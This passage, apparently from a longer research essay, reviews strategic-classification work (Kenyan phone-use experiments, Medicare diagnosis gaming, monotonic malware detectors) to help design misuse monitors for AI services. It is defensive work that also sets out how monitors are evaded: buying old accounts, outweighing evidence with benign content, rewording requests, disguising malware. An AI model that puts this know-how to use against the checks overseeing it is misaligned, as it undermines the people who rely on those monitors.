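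The ease of gaming also varied from person to person. Those who described themselves as good with technology found it about 9% easier, and someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Most of the harm that gaming does to a decision rule comes from these differences. If everyone sent ten extra texts, the rule could subtract ten. But if some people send five extra and others twenty, a high count may indicate either a high income or a talent for gaming.

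Björkegren and colleagues then built the costs into training. An ordinary regression chooses the weights that best predict an outcome y from observed behaviour x. In the linear case, it minimises the average of (y − α − βx)², where α is a constant and β the weight. They replaced x with x + β/c, the behaviour they expected once people knew the weight, where c is the cost of changing that behaviour. Raising a weight is then penalised during training, because it increases the gaming the model must allow for. They drew c from the estimated spread across people, so that the training also reflected differences in ability. The general theory of such rules is called strategic classification.

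They compared the result with LASSO, a common form of regression that keeps only a few features. Both rules were meant to identify people with high incomes, and participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified them as high-income.

| | Ordinary rule | Rule trained with costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cents per text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Cents per text received | 0.065 | 0 |
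| Cents per evening text | 0 | −0.121 |
| Cents per call made | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Error, normal behaviour | $3.574 | $3.583 |
| Error, rule kept secret | $3.549 | $3.525 |
| Error, rule disclosed | $3.675 | $3.484 |

The errors are root mean squared errors, which show how far payments typically were from what the researchers wanted to pay each person. On normal behaviour, the rule adjusted for costs had an error one cent higher than the ordinary rule's. It did slightly better than the ordinary rule when participants knew only that the app was looking for high earners, and 5% better when they could see every weight and try out an earnings calculator. Across all the characteristics the researchers tried to predict, adjusted rules did 12% better than ordinary ones when disclosed and 1% better when secret. Disclosure made the ordinary rules 17% less accurate and the adjusted rules 6% less accurate.

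These gains are modest, but the test was hard because phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so neither rule had much accuracy to lose. The comparison of disclosed income rules uses 90 weekly observations for the ordinary rule and 74 for the adjusted one. People's behavior under the disclosed ordinary rule also provides only a loose check on the cost estimates. The formula predicted that this rule's weights would lead people to send about 11 fewer texts and make about one more call a week. They sent 17.5 fewer texts and made 13.7 more calls, with standard errors of 15.7 and 7.9. Both changes were in the predicted direction, but the estimates are too noisy to confirm the formula.

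The adjusted rule still used texts sent, a feature that is easy to manipulate, but gave it only about a quarter of its former weight. Björkegren and colleagues also simulated dropping every easily manipulated feature and training an ordinary model on the rest. This made the models harder to game, but it sometimes discarded so much information that accuracy fell, and in extreme cases no useful feature remained. The Kenyan evidence therefore favours giving easily manipulated features less weight over removing them, at least where the people gaming the rule are ordinary phone owners with a few dollars at stake.

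An AI provider could adapt this experiment by paying security testers to make a test account look older, better connected or more ordinary, and varying the reward. It can't pay criminals to reveal their costs, and testers without criminal contacts would probably find some features more expensive to fake than a professional criminal would. The cost formula would also need to change, because someone who buys an old account pays once for several years of age instead of adding it a month at a time at increasing expense. Björkegren and colleagues sketch a version for decision trees in which a person pays a fixed amount to set a feature to any value. This is closer to how buying an account works, but they demonstrate it only on invented data.

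Side effects, where changing one feature also changes others, are a bigger problem. In Kenya, the researchers set these effects to zero because their estimates of them were too noisy. But buying an account changes a user's apparent age, payment history and identity in one transaction, so a provider that priced each feature separately would badly overestimate the cost of faking all of them.

### Cheaper ways to estimate costs

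Björkegren and colleagues also tested whether judgement could have replaced the experiment. They asked 171 people, including researchers, Busara staff and online workers in the United States, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payment. The costs implied by these predictions were generally too low, and their correlation with the measured costs was only 0.30. Even so, a model trained on the predictions did much better in simulation for one of two outcomes and slightly worse for the other. Security analysts know intruders' techniques better than the online workers know Kenyan texting habits, so the analysts' rankings may be more accurate. Nobody seems to have checked the pyramid's order against measured costs.

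Another possibility is to infer gaming from existing data. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg et al., 2024) takes its problem from Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. Private insurers report their members' diagnoses and receive more money for sicker members. Some report diagnoses that members don't have, which costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year. The government sees how many diagnoses each insurer reports but doesn't know the true number, or how much an insurer fears being caught.

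Chang and colleagues represent that reluctance with a number λ, which multiplies the cost of gaming. They prove that the reported data cannot determine λ. An insurer that reports many diagnoses may be gaming heavily or may have sick members, so the data give only a lower limit for λ. Ranking insurers by that limit can put them in the wrong order. In one of their examples, insurer 1 has a λ of 10 and a true diagnosis rate of 5%, and insurer 2 has a λ of 30 and a true rate of 12%. With a payout equal to the reported rate and a cost of λ times the squared exaggeration, insurer 1 reports 10% and insurer 2 about 14%. The lower limits are 5 for insurer 1 and 3.66 for insurer 2, so insurer 2 looks less reluctant to game, even though it exaggerated by less than 2 percentage points and insurer 1 by 5.

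Insurers can still be ranked correctly if one can estimate what each would have reported for the others' members. An insurer that would report more diagnoses than another for the same people is more willing to game. This makes ranking a causal problem, with the choice of insurer as the treatment. The proof requires that all insurers face the same payouts and basic costs, that the data include every relevant difference between their members, and that any kind of member could have ended up with any insurer. It also assumes that gaming explains every remaining difference between insurers.

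In artificial data with 20 insurers whose members differed strongly, seven audits guided by the best causal method found an average of 86% of the five worst offenders, compared with 52% for a standard method for finding unusual cases. When the insurers' members were alike, the two methods performed about equally well.

The real data gave much weaker support. Chang and colleagues used records of 37,893 Medicare patients, grouped healthcare providers by state, and ranked the states by their apparent willingness to over-report diabetes. They then compared this ranking with 104 facts about each state's healthcare. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which fits existing suspicions, but the largest of the five was only 0.29 (p = 0.036) and the other four were not significant at the usual 5% level. Even if none of the 104 facts were related to the ranking,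 about five would be expected to reach that level by chance.

An AI provider could try the method on large business customers that describe their own users' work, since each supplies hundreds of comparable cases. It won't help with accounts that people abandon within days. It also ranks actors rather than features, so it can point an investigator to a customer but can't show how much a clean payment history costs to fake. Chang and colleagues recommend running it first in "shadow", where staff see the results but do not act on them, because a small organisation would find it hard to fight a false accusation.

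Simulating adversaries with language models costs even less. A designer has a model play an adversary, gives it a goal, a budget, a description of the monitor and a list of prices, and records which features it changes. Thousands of runs with different budgets then show which feature the simulated adversaries tend to change first and how large a budget most of them need to evade the monitor.

The simulation's results depend on the prices entered at the start. If the designer enters $200 for an old account and the market price is $20, the simulated adversaries will avoid old accounts that real ones would buy. Having the model supply the prices doesn't solve this, because its training text may be years out of date. Safety training may also make it avoid, or fail to think of, methods that real criminals would use. Before relying on such a simulation, a designer should check whether it can reproduce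 measured costs, and the Kenyan estimates would make a good first test. Until then, it is better suited to listing routes the designer has overlooked, much as the Center used a language model to list implementations.

Rough estimates of what it costs to change features can still be useful. In a simulated population, Björkegren and colleagues found that an ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.27 on its training data and 3,961 once people responded to it. Their method reduced this to 1.94 with exact costs. When they gave the method doubled costs and ignored side effects between features, the error was 10.83, much higher than with exact costs but still far below the ordinary regression's. They designed the population so that some people could game the model ten times as easily as others, so ratios like these are unlikely in practice.

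### Eight features of one account

Market prices are a more direct way to rank features that people already trade. Björkegren and colleagues cite an index of underground markets in which 1,000 Instagram likes cost $6 and 1,000 Twitter retweets cost $25, which suggests that retweets are harder to fake. The same approach can rank the features of an AI service account.

Suppose an adversary plans a campaign of 1,000 harmful requests and expects to make $10,000 from it. The provider bans each account after about 200 requests, so the campaign needs five accounts. The prices below are illustrative assumptions. Rank 1 is the hardest feature to change. The judgement column shows how a designer might rank the features using MITRE's levels.

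| Suspicious feature to change | Rank by judgement | Assumed price | Price per campaign | Rank by price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network actions that carry out the attack | 1 | half the proceeds | $5,000 | 1 |
| Recently opened account | 2 | $30 per account | $150 | 4 |
| No identity check | 3 | $60 per account | $300 | 3 |
| Links to banned accounts | 4 | $100 per account | $500 | 2 |
| Virtual payment card | 5 | $8 per account | $40 | 5 |
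| Sign-in through a known proxy | 6 | $3 per account | $15 | 7 |
| Disposable email address | 7 | $1 per account | $5 | 8 |
| Suspicious wording | 8 | $0.02 per request | $20 | 6 |

The network actions rank the same by judgement and by price. Account age ranks second by judgement but only fourth by price, because old accounts are for sale.

Links between accounts are a stronger signal than they appear. The adversary could in principle avoid creating them, but he would need a separate device, connection and means of payment for every account, and would lose the savings from running many accounts together.

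Wording ranks last by judgement but two places higher by price, because the adversary has to disguise every request but needs only one email address per account. Its position also depends on how quickly the provider bans accounts. If bans came after 1,000 requests instead of 200, one account would be enough, the price of a different card would fall to $8, and wording, at $20, would move up to fifth. The assumed two cents per request covers only a change of words. An adversary who needs a working exploit for a particular flaw can describe it in many ways but still has to ask for it, so the substance of a request may belong much nearer the top, which a single low ranking for "content" would hide.

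Adding up the prices of separate features is most misleading when one purchase changes several of them. Suppose that the provider flags an account for any one of five things: recent opening, no identity check, links to banned accounts, a virtual card or a disposable email address. The adversary must fix all five, and the prices in the table add up to $995. That would stop a spammer who expects to make $500, but not someone who expects $10,000. Now suppose that stolen logins of long-standing customers cost $10 each. Five of them cost $50 and fix all five features, so the checks no longer stop the spammer either. The provider can still check the network actions, the sign-in address and the requests.

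## Setting the decision rule when adversaries will respond

Estimates of how hard features are to fake help a designer only if they change the rule for flagging cases. Strategic classification treats choosing that rule as a game in which the designer moves first and adversaries then adapt. The best rule in this game may perform poorly on the data the designer has today.

### The game and its solution

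Hardt and colleagues call the players Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) every possible set of features. A contestant with features x can then change them to y at a cost c(x, y), which both players know. The contestant's payoff is f(y) − c(x, y), and the best response is the y that maximizes it. Going from rejection to acceptance adds 2 to f(y), so a contestant who would be rejected changes features only if some accepted y costs less than 2 to reach. Jury's payoff is the probability that the verdict on the changed features matches the truth about the original ones, so a harmful account that acquires a clean record and is accepted counts as an error.

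Finding the best rule is hard in general, because any change to it can send contestants somewhere new. It becomes much easier if costs are separable, which in the simplest case means c(x, y) = max(0, g(y) − g(x)), where g is the price of acquiring a set of features from nothing. A family with 50 books that wants to own 100 pays for the other 50, and getting rid of books is free. The solution then takes four steps:

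1. A rejected contestant looks for the cheapest set of features that the rule accepts. Since g is the same for everyone, so is the cheapest accepted set. Call its price t.
2. Someone with features x can reach that set for t − g(x), and will do so if this is less than 2. The rule therefore lets in everyone with g(x) above t − 2, whatever its other details.
3. The simple rule "accept features priced at t or more" lets in exactly the same people, so Jury loses nothing by considering only rules of this kind.
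4. Only t remains to choose. With m labelled examples, at most m + 1 values of t give different results, so a computer can try them all and keep the one with the fewest errors.

Hardt and colleagues prove that, given enough examples, this procedure will very probably come within any chosen margin of the best accuracy that any rule could achieve against contestants who respond optimally to that rule. The procedure runs in manageable time even when the true distinction between good and bad cases is too complicated to learn efficiently. By their formula, getting within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million labelled examples, but this is a worst-case bound and far fewer may be enough. The guarantee is relative to the best achievable accuracy, which is low if the features of harmful and harmless accounts are about equally hard to acquire.

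Separable costs don't account for an adversary who can choose between routes, such as building up a record or buying a stolen login, and will take the cheaper one. Hardt and colleagues extend the method to k routes by setting a threshold for each and accepting only those who pass them all, but with m examples, the number of combinations to search grows as m to the power k. With 1,000 examples, two routes mean about a million combinations and four mean a trillion. For costs with no such structure, they show that even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which almost certainly rules out an efficient method that works in every case.

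### A cut-off for trust scores

Suppose a monitor gives each account a trust score from 0 to 100, and accounts with a true score of 50 or more are harmless while the rest are harmful. Access is worth 10 to everyone and each point costs 0.5 to fake, so nobody will fake more than 20 points. If the cut-off is 50, every adversary with a true score above 30 gets in. At 70, no adversary can profitably get in, but anyone with a true score above 50 still can. If faking costs only 0.25 a point, adversaries can fake 40 points and the cut-off has to rise to 90. Below 0.2 a point, it would have to rise above 100, so no cut-off on the scale separates the two groups.

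The higher cut-off is accurate only if honest users fake points too. Someone with a true score of 55 has to spend 7.5 to reach 70. Many honest users won't do this, because they don't know the rule, don't know how to raise their score or think faking is dishonest. If none of them do, a cut-off of 70 rejects every honest user with a score between 50 and 70. When honest users' scores are spread evenly from 50 to 100, that is a false positive rate of 40%. At a cut-off of 90, it is 80%.

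Now add 100 adversaries with scores spread evenly from 0 to 50, all of whom game their scores. A cut-off of 50 admits 40 of them and rejects no honest users. Each point added to the cut-off stops two more adversaries and rejects 20 more honest users, so raising it makes sense only if admitting an adversary is more than ten times as bad as rejecting an honest user. That may well be true for a biological weapons monitor, but it is unlikely for a spam monitor.

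*Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (Lechner and Urner, 2022) builds this concern into training. Its measure counts an error when the rule misjudges someone's original features or rejects someone who could get accepted by changing those features. An honest user who has to fake points therefore counts as an error, even if the faking succeeds. In the trust-score example, this measure favours the original cut-off of 50, because it weights every error equally and honest users are far more numerous.

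### Changing a feature or what it stands for

The game so far assumes that responding to a rule never makes anyone less harmful. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, drop this assumption and distinguish gaming, which changes only the verdict, from improvement, which also changes the trait being judged. In their example, a software company prefers applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. If people contribute because they are already skilled, an applicant who contributes more to impress the company does not become better at the job. If contributing teaches people to program, the same rule produces better programmers. Skill and contributions are correlated in the company's data in both cases.

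Miller and colleagues measure improvement as the average true outcome after people have responded to the rule, minus the average before. If the difference is positive, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise it encourages gaming. Suppose a provider finds less misuse on accounts with two-factor sign-in, which requires a code as well as a password. Careful people may be more likely to turn it on, or it may keep thieves out. If it keeps thieves out, rewarding it will reduce misuse even when customers turn it on only for the reward. The provider could find out by prompting a random half of its customers to turn it on and comparing later misuse between the two halves.

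A rule based on a symptom of the outcome, rather than a cause, can still produce improvement if the easiest way to change the symptom is to change its cause. A customer flagged for sign-ins from many places, for example, may find it easiest to stop sharing the password. How people respond therefore depends on how hard each change is, as well as on what causes what. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone with a general method for designing rules that produce improvement could also use it to discover causes from data, so designing such rules is at least as hard as causal discovery.

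Jury's payoff counts a spammer who deletes the malicious link and then gets through as an error, because the original message was spam, even though the message that arrives is harmless. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) generalises the game so that the true outcome can change along with the features, and its learning algorithm has to anticipate both changes. For a monitor, scoring decisions against the changed outcome is more sensible whenever evading the rule means abandoning the harm.

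### When chance helps

If faking costs 0.1 a point, adversaries will find it worthwhile to move up to 100 points, and any cut-off on the trust scale admits practically everybody. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that a randomized rule can do better. In its simplest example, half the people have a feature value of 1 and are unqualified, and the other half have a value of 2 and are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and moving from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. Every fixed rule gets half the cases wrong, because if it accepts only 2s, all the 1s become 2s. A rule that accepts every 2 and accepts each 1 with probability 0.5 gets 75% right on average. Moving to 2 would raise a 1's chance of acceptance by 0.5, which only offsets the cost of moving, so the 1s gain nothing by it and stay where they are.

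On the trust scale, the monitor could accept everyone at 50 or above and lower the chance of acceptance by one percentage point for each point below 50. An account at 20 would get in 70% of the time. Each faked point would then add one percentage point to an adversary's chance of acceptance. Because acceptance is worth 10, that is an average gain of 0.1, the same amount the adversary loses by faking the point. Nobody gains by faking, no honest user loses access, and the monitor turns away a quarter of the adversaries.

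Randomizing decisions improves accuracy mainly when adversaries find it worth the effort to reach the top of the scale, or when some changes take no effort. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, unqualified people can imitate some of the qualified ones without effort, and randomizing raises accuracy from two-thirds to about 97%. If a higher fixed cut-off is available and people respond as the model assumes, randomizing adds little accuracy, though it can spare honest users the effort of faking.

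The model gives everyone a single draw, but a rejected adversary can open another account and try again. With a 70% chance each time, at least one of three attempts will succeed 97% of the time. The provider would have to tie the draw to something hard to replace, such as a verified identity. It would also have to stick to the rule. Once nobody is faking, the provider can see that the accounts below 50 are harmful, and it will be tempted to reject them all. If adversaries expect that, they go back to faking. Braverman and Garg prove that every random rule that beats the best fixed one is unstable in this way. They suggest making the features noisier, for instance by restricting what the decision-maker may see, because this is easier to commit to. In some of their examples, the noise also increases accuracy.

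### Suspicion that harmless material cannot lower

An adversary who cannot remove incriminating evidence may try to outweigh it with benign evidence. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) recounts how Lowd and Meek showed, more than twenty years ago, that spammers could evade filters by adding "good words" typical of legitimate email. The trick works on monitors that let benign evidence cancel incriminating evidence. Suppose a request for a working exploit adds 3 to an account's suspicion score and each ordinary programming question subtracts 0.1. Forty ordinary questions bring the total down to −1, although the account has still asked for the exploit.

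A monotonic classifier prevents this because adding material can raise its suspicion score but never lower it. The simplest version allows no negative weights, so the ordinary questions have no effect and the score stays at 3. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives the general condition. The designer lists the changes an adversary can make. If none of them can lower any feature, and the score never falls when a feature rises, then a flagged case stays flagged whichever of them the adversary makes. The paper also proves the converse, that any detector with this guarantee can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier on suitably reworked features. No other kind of classifier provides the guarantee, so a designer who wants it has to look for better features.

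The condition rules out many common features, including anything measured as a share, because an adversary can dilute a share. For example, an adversary can lower the percentage of their requests that are harmful by sending more harmless ones. A monitor that counts harmful requests meets the condition.

The guarantee has usually reduced accuracy. Incer, Theodorides, Afroz and Wagner proposed monotonic malware detection in 2018, and Herzog and colleagues report that it lowered the detection rate by about 13%. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that monotonic classifiers averaged 99% accuracy on a small collection of PDF files, with a false positive rate under 2%. An ordinary neural network reached 99.9% accuracy with a false positive rate of 0.07%. At those rates, a million harmless files would produce about 700 false alarms from the ordinary network and up to 20,000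 from the monotonic classifiers.

Herzog and colleagues tried to reduce the loss with MalSets, a detector for Android malware. It converts each app feature, such as a permission, into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest number in each position across the app's features. Adding a feature can raise these maximums but cannot lower them. MalSets then combines the maximums using only non-negative weights. The researchers trained MalSets and the detectors they compared it with on apps from 2021, then tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, updating each detector every month with 400 newly labelled apps. They measured performance with F1, a score that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

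| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotonic | Share of F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

Herzog and colleagues attacked the detectors by grafting up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps onto each malicious app. No attack got past a monotonic detector, but attackers who knew everything about the model evaded all but one of the existing non-monotonic detectors at least 95% of the time. When they constrained only the last layer of the neural network, its F1 fell to 17.5 and the same attack still always succeeded.

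In another test, attackers disguised every malicious app and the detectors learned from the disguised versions. The unconstrained version of MalSets fell from 48.1 to 36.7, and to 30.3 when attackers also kept their apps from looking uncertain enough for human review. MalSets with the constraint stayed at 38.4. On these data, the constraint loses almost 10 points when no attackers use disguises and gains about 2 to 8 when they all do. A provider with few adaptive adversaries might do better without it.

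Another drawback of monotonic rules for account monitors is that if nothing can lower suspicion, a long payment history or a verified identity can't count in a user's favour. But the guarantee only requires that suspicion never fall in response to changes the adversary can make. A designer can apply the constraint to features that are easy to add, such as harmless requests, and let features that are hard to obtain lower suspicion. The guarantee then holds only for adversaries who can't obtain those features. It also doesn't stop adversaries from poisoning the training data or removing the incriminating material.

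### Features an attack needs

It is hard for attackers to remove the incriminating part of an attack when that part also does the damage. A conserved feature is one that an attack needs in order to work, such as the malicious link in a spam message or the commands that encrypt a victim's files. In Miller and colleagues' terms, changing such a feature is "improvement", because it makes the attack harmless.

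An attack has to preserve its function, but it can often perform that function in another form. A phishing email can replace its link with a QR code. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of a Windows program that calls CreateFileEx in place of CreateFile. A detector will miss the switch if it counts only one of these calls instead of both together. Their system, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of disguised malware. Its first layer combines features so that none of the known disguises lowers any of the combined values, and a monotonic classifier then uses those values to decide whether a program is malware. This protection is guaranteed only for the disguises in the training examples, so a new substitution can still get through.

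Gimenez and colleagues also chose 40 features by hand that are difficult to change without the malware's source code, such as the number of functions a program imports. EMBER, a standard feature set, has several thousand. They argue that criminals who rent malware often lack the source code and so cannot easily remove an import. This argument is weaker for groups that can rebuild their own malware, such as the espionage group Anthropic described. Gimenez and colleagues report that their robust designs caused a limited loss of detection performance.

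### Weighting features by their cost

Few features are fully conserved, so a designer may prefer to give each a weight that reflects the cost of changing it. Hardt and colleagues tried this in 2015 on 7,076 reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places. They used 15 features and assigned the costs themselves, mostly by considering how much revenue a spammer would lose. They set the cost of adding words at 0.1 and the cost of gaining followers at 1. Removing web addresses or phone numbers also had a cost of 1, since spam without contact details earns little.

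With costs like these, the best rule in the model weights features in proportion to their cost, and the data determine only the cut-off. The rule therefore gives full weight to any feature that is costly to fake, even if it has little to do with spam. Employers may have made the same mistake when they switched from cover letters to reputation scores. This result follows from an unrealistic part of the cost formula, which lets a contestant offset the cost of raising one feature by lowering another. A real adversary can't give up two years of account age to get a better payment record.

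Hardt and colleagues simulated errors of this kind by training the rule on one set of costs and having spammers respond to another. The true costs included a term missing from the assumed costs, and the angle between the assumed and true weight vectors was about 23 degrees. The rule still beat a support vector machine, a standard classifier that does not account for gaming, even when spammers could change their features only slightly. The standard classifier was more accurate when there was no gaming.

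They then mixed the two sets of weights, in effect treating the standard classifier's score as one more feature that is somewhat costly to fake. The mixtures often balanced accuracy and resistance to gaming better than either rule alone. At one extreme, the mixture keeps all the standard classifier's weights and only shifts its cut-off, which an operator could do to an existing monitor in an afternoon. The Kenyan experiment, which used measured costs, is consistent with these findings.

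### Unknown costs, imperfect adversaries and secret rules

The trust-score example shows how much a wrong estimate of the cost of faking can matter. If the designer assumes that faking costs 0.5 a point and it really costs 0.25, a cut-off of 70 admits 40 of the 100 adversaries. If the designer makes the opposite mistake and sets the cut-off at 90, that cut-off shuts out 400 of the 1,000 honest users, even if all of them are willing to fake points.

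Smaller errors do less damage. Lechner and Urner replace exact costs with a map of which changes are worth making, and prove that a rule trained on a slightly wrong map performs almost as well on the true one. In *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) study how much harder learning becomes when each case has up to k possible disguises. If the monitor sees the original features before choosing its rule, its mistakes while learning grow with the logarithm of k. If it has to choose first, they grow in proportion to k. Going from 10 possible disguises to 1,000 roughly triples the mistakes when the monitor sees the features first, and multiplies them by 100 when it doesn't. Most account monitors have to choose first. Cohen and colleagues also assume that the truth about each case comes out afterwards, but the operators of these monitors don't learn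 it for every case.

Adversaries may also respond less rationally than the model predicts. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choices in which people tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point and overrate small probabilities. Some adversaries therefore give up on disguises that would have been worthwhile, so a rule that expects these disguises rejects people it should accept, which the paper calls over-defence. In the trust-score example, adversaries who feel losses twice as strongly as gains would move only 10 points, and a cut-off of 60 would be enough.

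The opposite error, under-defence, occurs when people make larger changes than a rational person would. An adversary who overrates access and spends 15 to get it can move 30 points, so a cut-off of 70 no longer stops those who score between 40 and 50. Lv and colleagues prove that either error can reduce accuracy, and they propose training the rule on biased responses. Research on individuals' decisions about money and health identified these biases, but a criminal business or an AI agent may not share them. A designer would do better to look at how large past adversaries' changes were, where records exist.

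The game also assumes that Jury publishes the rule. Herzog and colleagues' attacks give some idea of how much secrecy helps. Against non-monotonic detectors, attackers with full knowledge of the model succeeded 96% of the time on average. Attackers who could see only whether the detector accepted each attempt, and who added random pieces of harmless code, succeeded 62% of the time. Secrecy therefore stopped about a third of the attacks when adversaries could make 100 additions and check the result after each one. It should stop more if the monitor limits attempts or delays its verdicts.

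Language models offer a different way to set the rule. In *Breaking the Gradient Barrier* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2025), the designer prompts a model with labelled examples to predict how people will change their features and judge them accordingly. When behaviour shifts, the designer can supply new examples instead of retraining the model. The paper proves that a simplified linear version of such a model can reproduce the calculations of both players in the game as it processes the prompt.

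On a large set of phishing web addresses, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was 86.5% accurate when it allowed for manipulation and 79.1% accurate when it didn't. The corresponding figures for a linear classifier were 63.2% and 57.4%. Replacing the linear classifier that ignored manipulation with GPT-4o added about 22 percentage points, and allowing for manipulation added about 7 more. The manipulations came from an assumed cost formula and from people who knew the decision rule, so the test doesn't show how the method would fare against real phishers. The results suggest that a designer with a weak classifier may gain more by making better use of the available features than by modelling the adversary.

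## How much weight content should keep

After working out how hard each feature is to fake and choosing a kind of rule, a designer still has to decide whether the monitor should use text at all and, if so, how much weight to give it.

### The case for dropping it and the case for keeping it

The first reason to drop content is that it is easy to reword, and AI makes rewording even easier because an adversary no longer has to work out alone what a monitor might check. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) compared language models' advice on raising a score with the response that theory predicts. In most settings the advice raised scores by about as much as the predicted response, although the models had no access to the scoring formula and sometimes recommended more effort than the reward justified. A chatbot may therefore bring ordinary people close to the best response that strategic classification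 assumes.

Unlike a payment record, the text of a request can also contain arguments, and a monitor built on a language model may accept a plausible reason given there. A low weight limits the damage from a merely noisy feature, but a persuasive argument can turn a correct judgement into a wrong one, so that the monitor would have been more accurate without the text.

The harm is often in the text itself. A provider that wants to stop its model from explaining how to make a nerve agent has to check what the model writes, because a user's payment history won't show whether the model gave that explanation. Features that are hard to fake are also little help with a first offence. Someone who has used an account honestly for three years and then decides to write threats to a former partner still has an honest customer's record. Insiders are just as hard to catch this way, since a bank employee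 who asks the company's AI agent to export customer files has real credentials, the right laptop and a good reason to be on the network.

Many adversaries may also never adapt. Direct evidence is scarce, and the best comes from the Kenyan phone experiment. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of that study, reports what people did when they knew the app would reward them for looking like high earners but didn't know how it recognised one. The rule rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts. Participants made about 7 fewer calls a week and sent about 14 more texts. Both changes were in the wrong direction, but with standard errors of 10 and 16, neither is distinguishable from zero. A criminal group would try harder, but someone who misuses a model once, on impulse, may not try at all.

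The arguments for dropping content are good reasons to trust it less. Whether they justify ignoring it depends on how much weight it should keep, which economists have studied in some detail.

### Less weight, but seldom none

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider a designer who sees one number, x, that people can inflate. Each person has a natural level η, which is what x would be if nobody had a reason to inflate it, and a gaming ability γ. The designer's decision is βx plus a constant, where β is the weight given to x, and the designer wants it to be as close as possible to η. Given that weight, each person produces x = η + mβγ, where m measures how easy x is to manipulate in general.

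The constant can cancel the average amount of gaming, so gaming adds error only when some people do more of it than others, as with the extra texts in Kenya. If η and γ are unrelated, each has a variance of 1, and m is 1, the average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term is the error from underusing x, and the second is the error from uneven gaming. The second term grows quickly with β because a higher weight both encourages gaming and passes more of it into the decision.

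| Rule | Weight on x | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the feature | 0 | 1.00 |
| Naive forecast | 1 | 1.00 |
| Retrain until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Best committed rule | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A naive designer fits the rule to data from before anyone had a reason to game the feature, gets a weight of 1, and in this example does no better than by ignoring the feature. Retraining on the gamed data lowers the weight to 0.5. That discourages gaming, so the next round of retraining raises the weight to 0.8. The weight eventually settles at about 0.68, where the rule fits the data it produces.

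The designer can still do better by going lower. Because the fit is best at 0.68, a slightly smaller weight barely worsens it but discourages gaming by an amount that matters. The two effects balance at 0.59. That weight is hard to stick to, because once people game less, a weight of 0.74 would fit the new data better. A team that retrains its monitor automatically would raise the weight and lose the benefit. In this example, though, most of the improvement comes from abandoning the naive rule, and committing to the lower weight adds only about a tenth to what retraining achieves on the remaining error.

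The best weight approaches zero as manipulation gets easier, but never reaches it. If m is 10 instead of 1, the formula gives about 0.16, and if m is 100, about 0.04. Weights that small may not justify the effort of collecting the feature, even though using it would still improve accuracy.

The example assumes that gaming ability is unrelated to the trait the designer cares about, which fits monitors badly because adversaries have much more reason than honest users to disguise their text. Frankel and Kartik allow for this with a negative correlation between η and γ, which they find plausible for sellers who buy fake reviews and also cut corners on their products. Light gaming then moves the worst cases closer to the rest, so each remaining point of difference means more. With a correlation of −0.8 and m at 0.2, the best weight is about 1.14, higher than the naive forecast's. With m back at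 1, it is 0.53. The advice to use less than the naive weight is therefore safe for text that adversaries disguise heavily, but it can be wrong for text they barely change.

Most monitors use several features. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the problem to this case and finds that the best committed rule reduces weight most on the features where people's ability to game varies most. Suppose two features measure the same quality equally well, with independent errors, and a naive forecast gives each a weight of 0.33. If gaming ability varies twice as much on the second feature and all the other variances are 1, Ball's equations give committed weights of about 0.33 and 0.26. Every weight stays above zero unless the features' errors are correlated, in which case a weight can fall to zero or below because the rule may use one feature to cancel the errors in another.

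Designers do remove features outright, however. In 2024 the agency that runs Medicare dropped two diagnoses, angina and a form of malnutrition, from its payment formula to make it less sensitive to how aggressively insurers report illness. In *Strategic Feature Selection*, Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026) ask when this makes sense for an institution that can't tune each weight separately but can choose which features to include and shrink all the weights with one common setting. They find that excluding a feature only because people can manipulate it is generally a mistake. If the feature predicts well and the others are about as easy to manipulate, the institution should keep it and shrink all the weights more.

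Removing a feature makes sense when it predicts little that the others don't, or when a feature that is harder to fake carries much the same information. For example, a user's claim to work at a hospital adds almost nothing once the provider has confirmed an email address at the hospital's domain. Removal can also help when some features are so much easier to fake than others that no common setting suits them all. This problem is acute for a monitor that combines wording with payment history, but its designer can usually solve it by giving wording its own, smaller weight. In this model, excluding a feature never improves accuracy if the designer can weight features separately. However, the model assumes that the designer knows how hard each feature is to fake and has data from before the gaming began. Kaur and colleagues also tested their method on simulated over-reporting, so the result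 is better supported as theory than as a prediction of how real monitors will perform.

### What a content flag shows after adversaries adapt

A single weight hides the fact that the presence and absence of a suspicious feature are separate pieces of evidence, which can decay at very different rates. This difference matters a good deal in practice.

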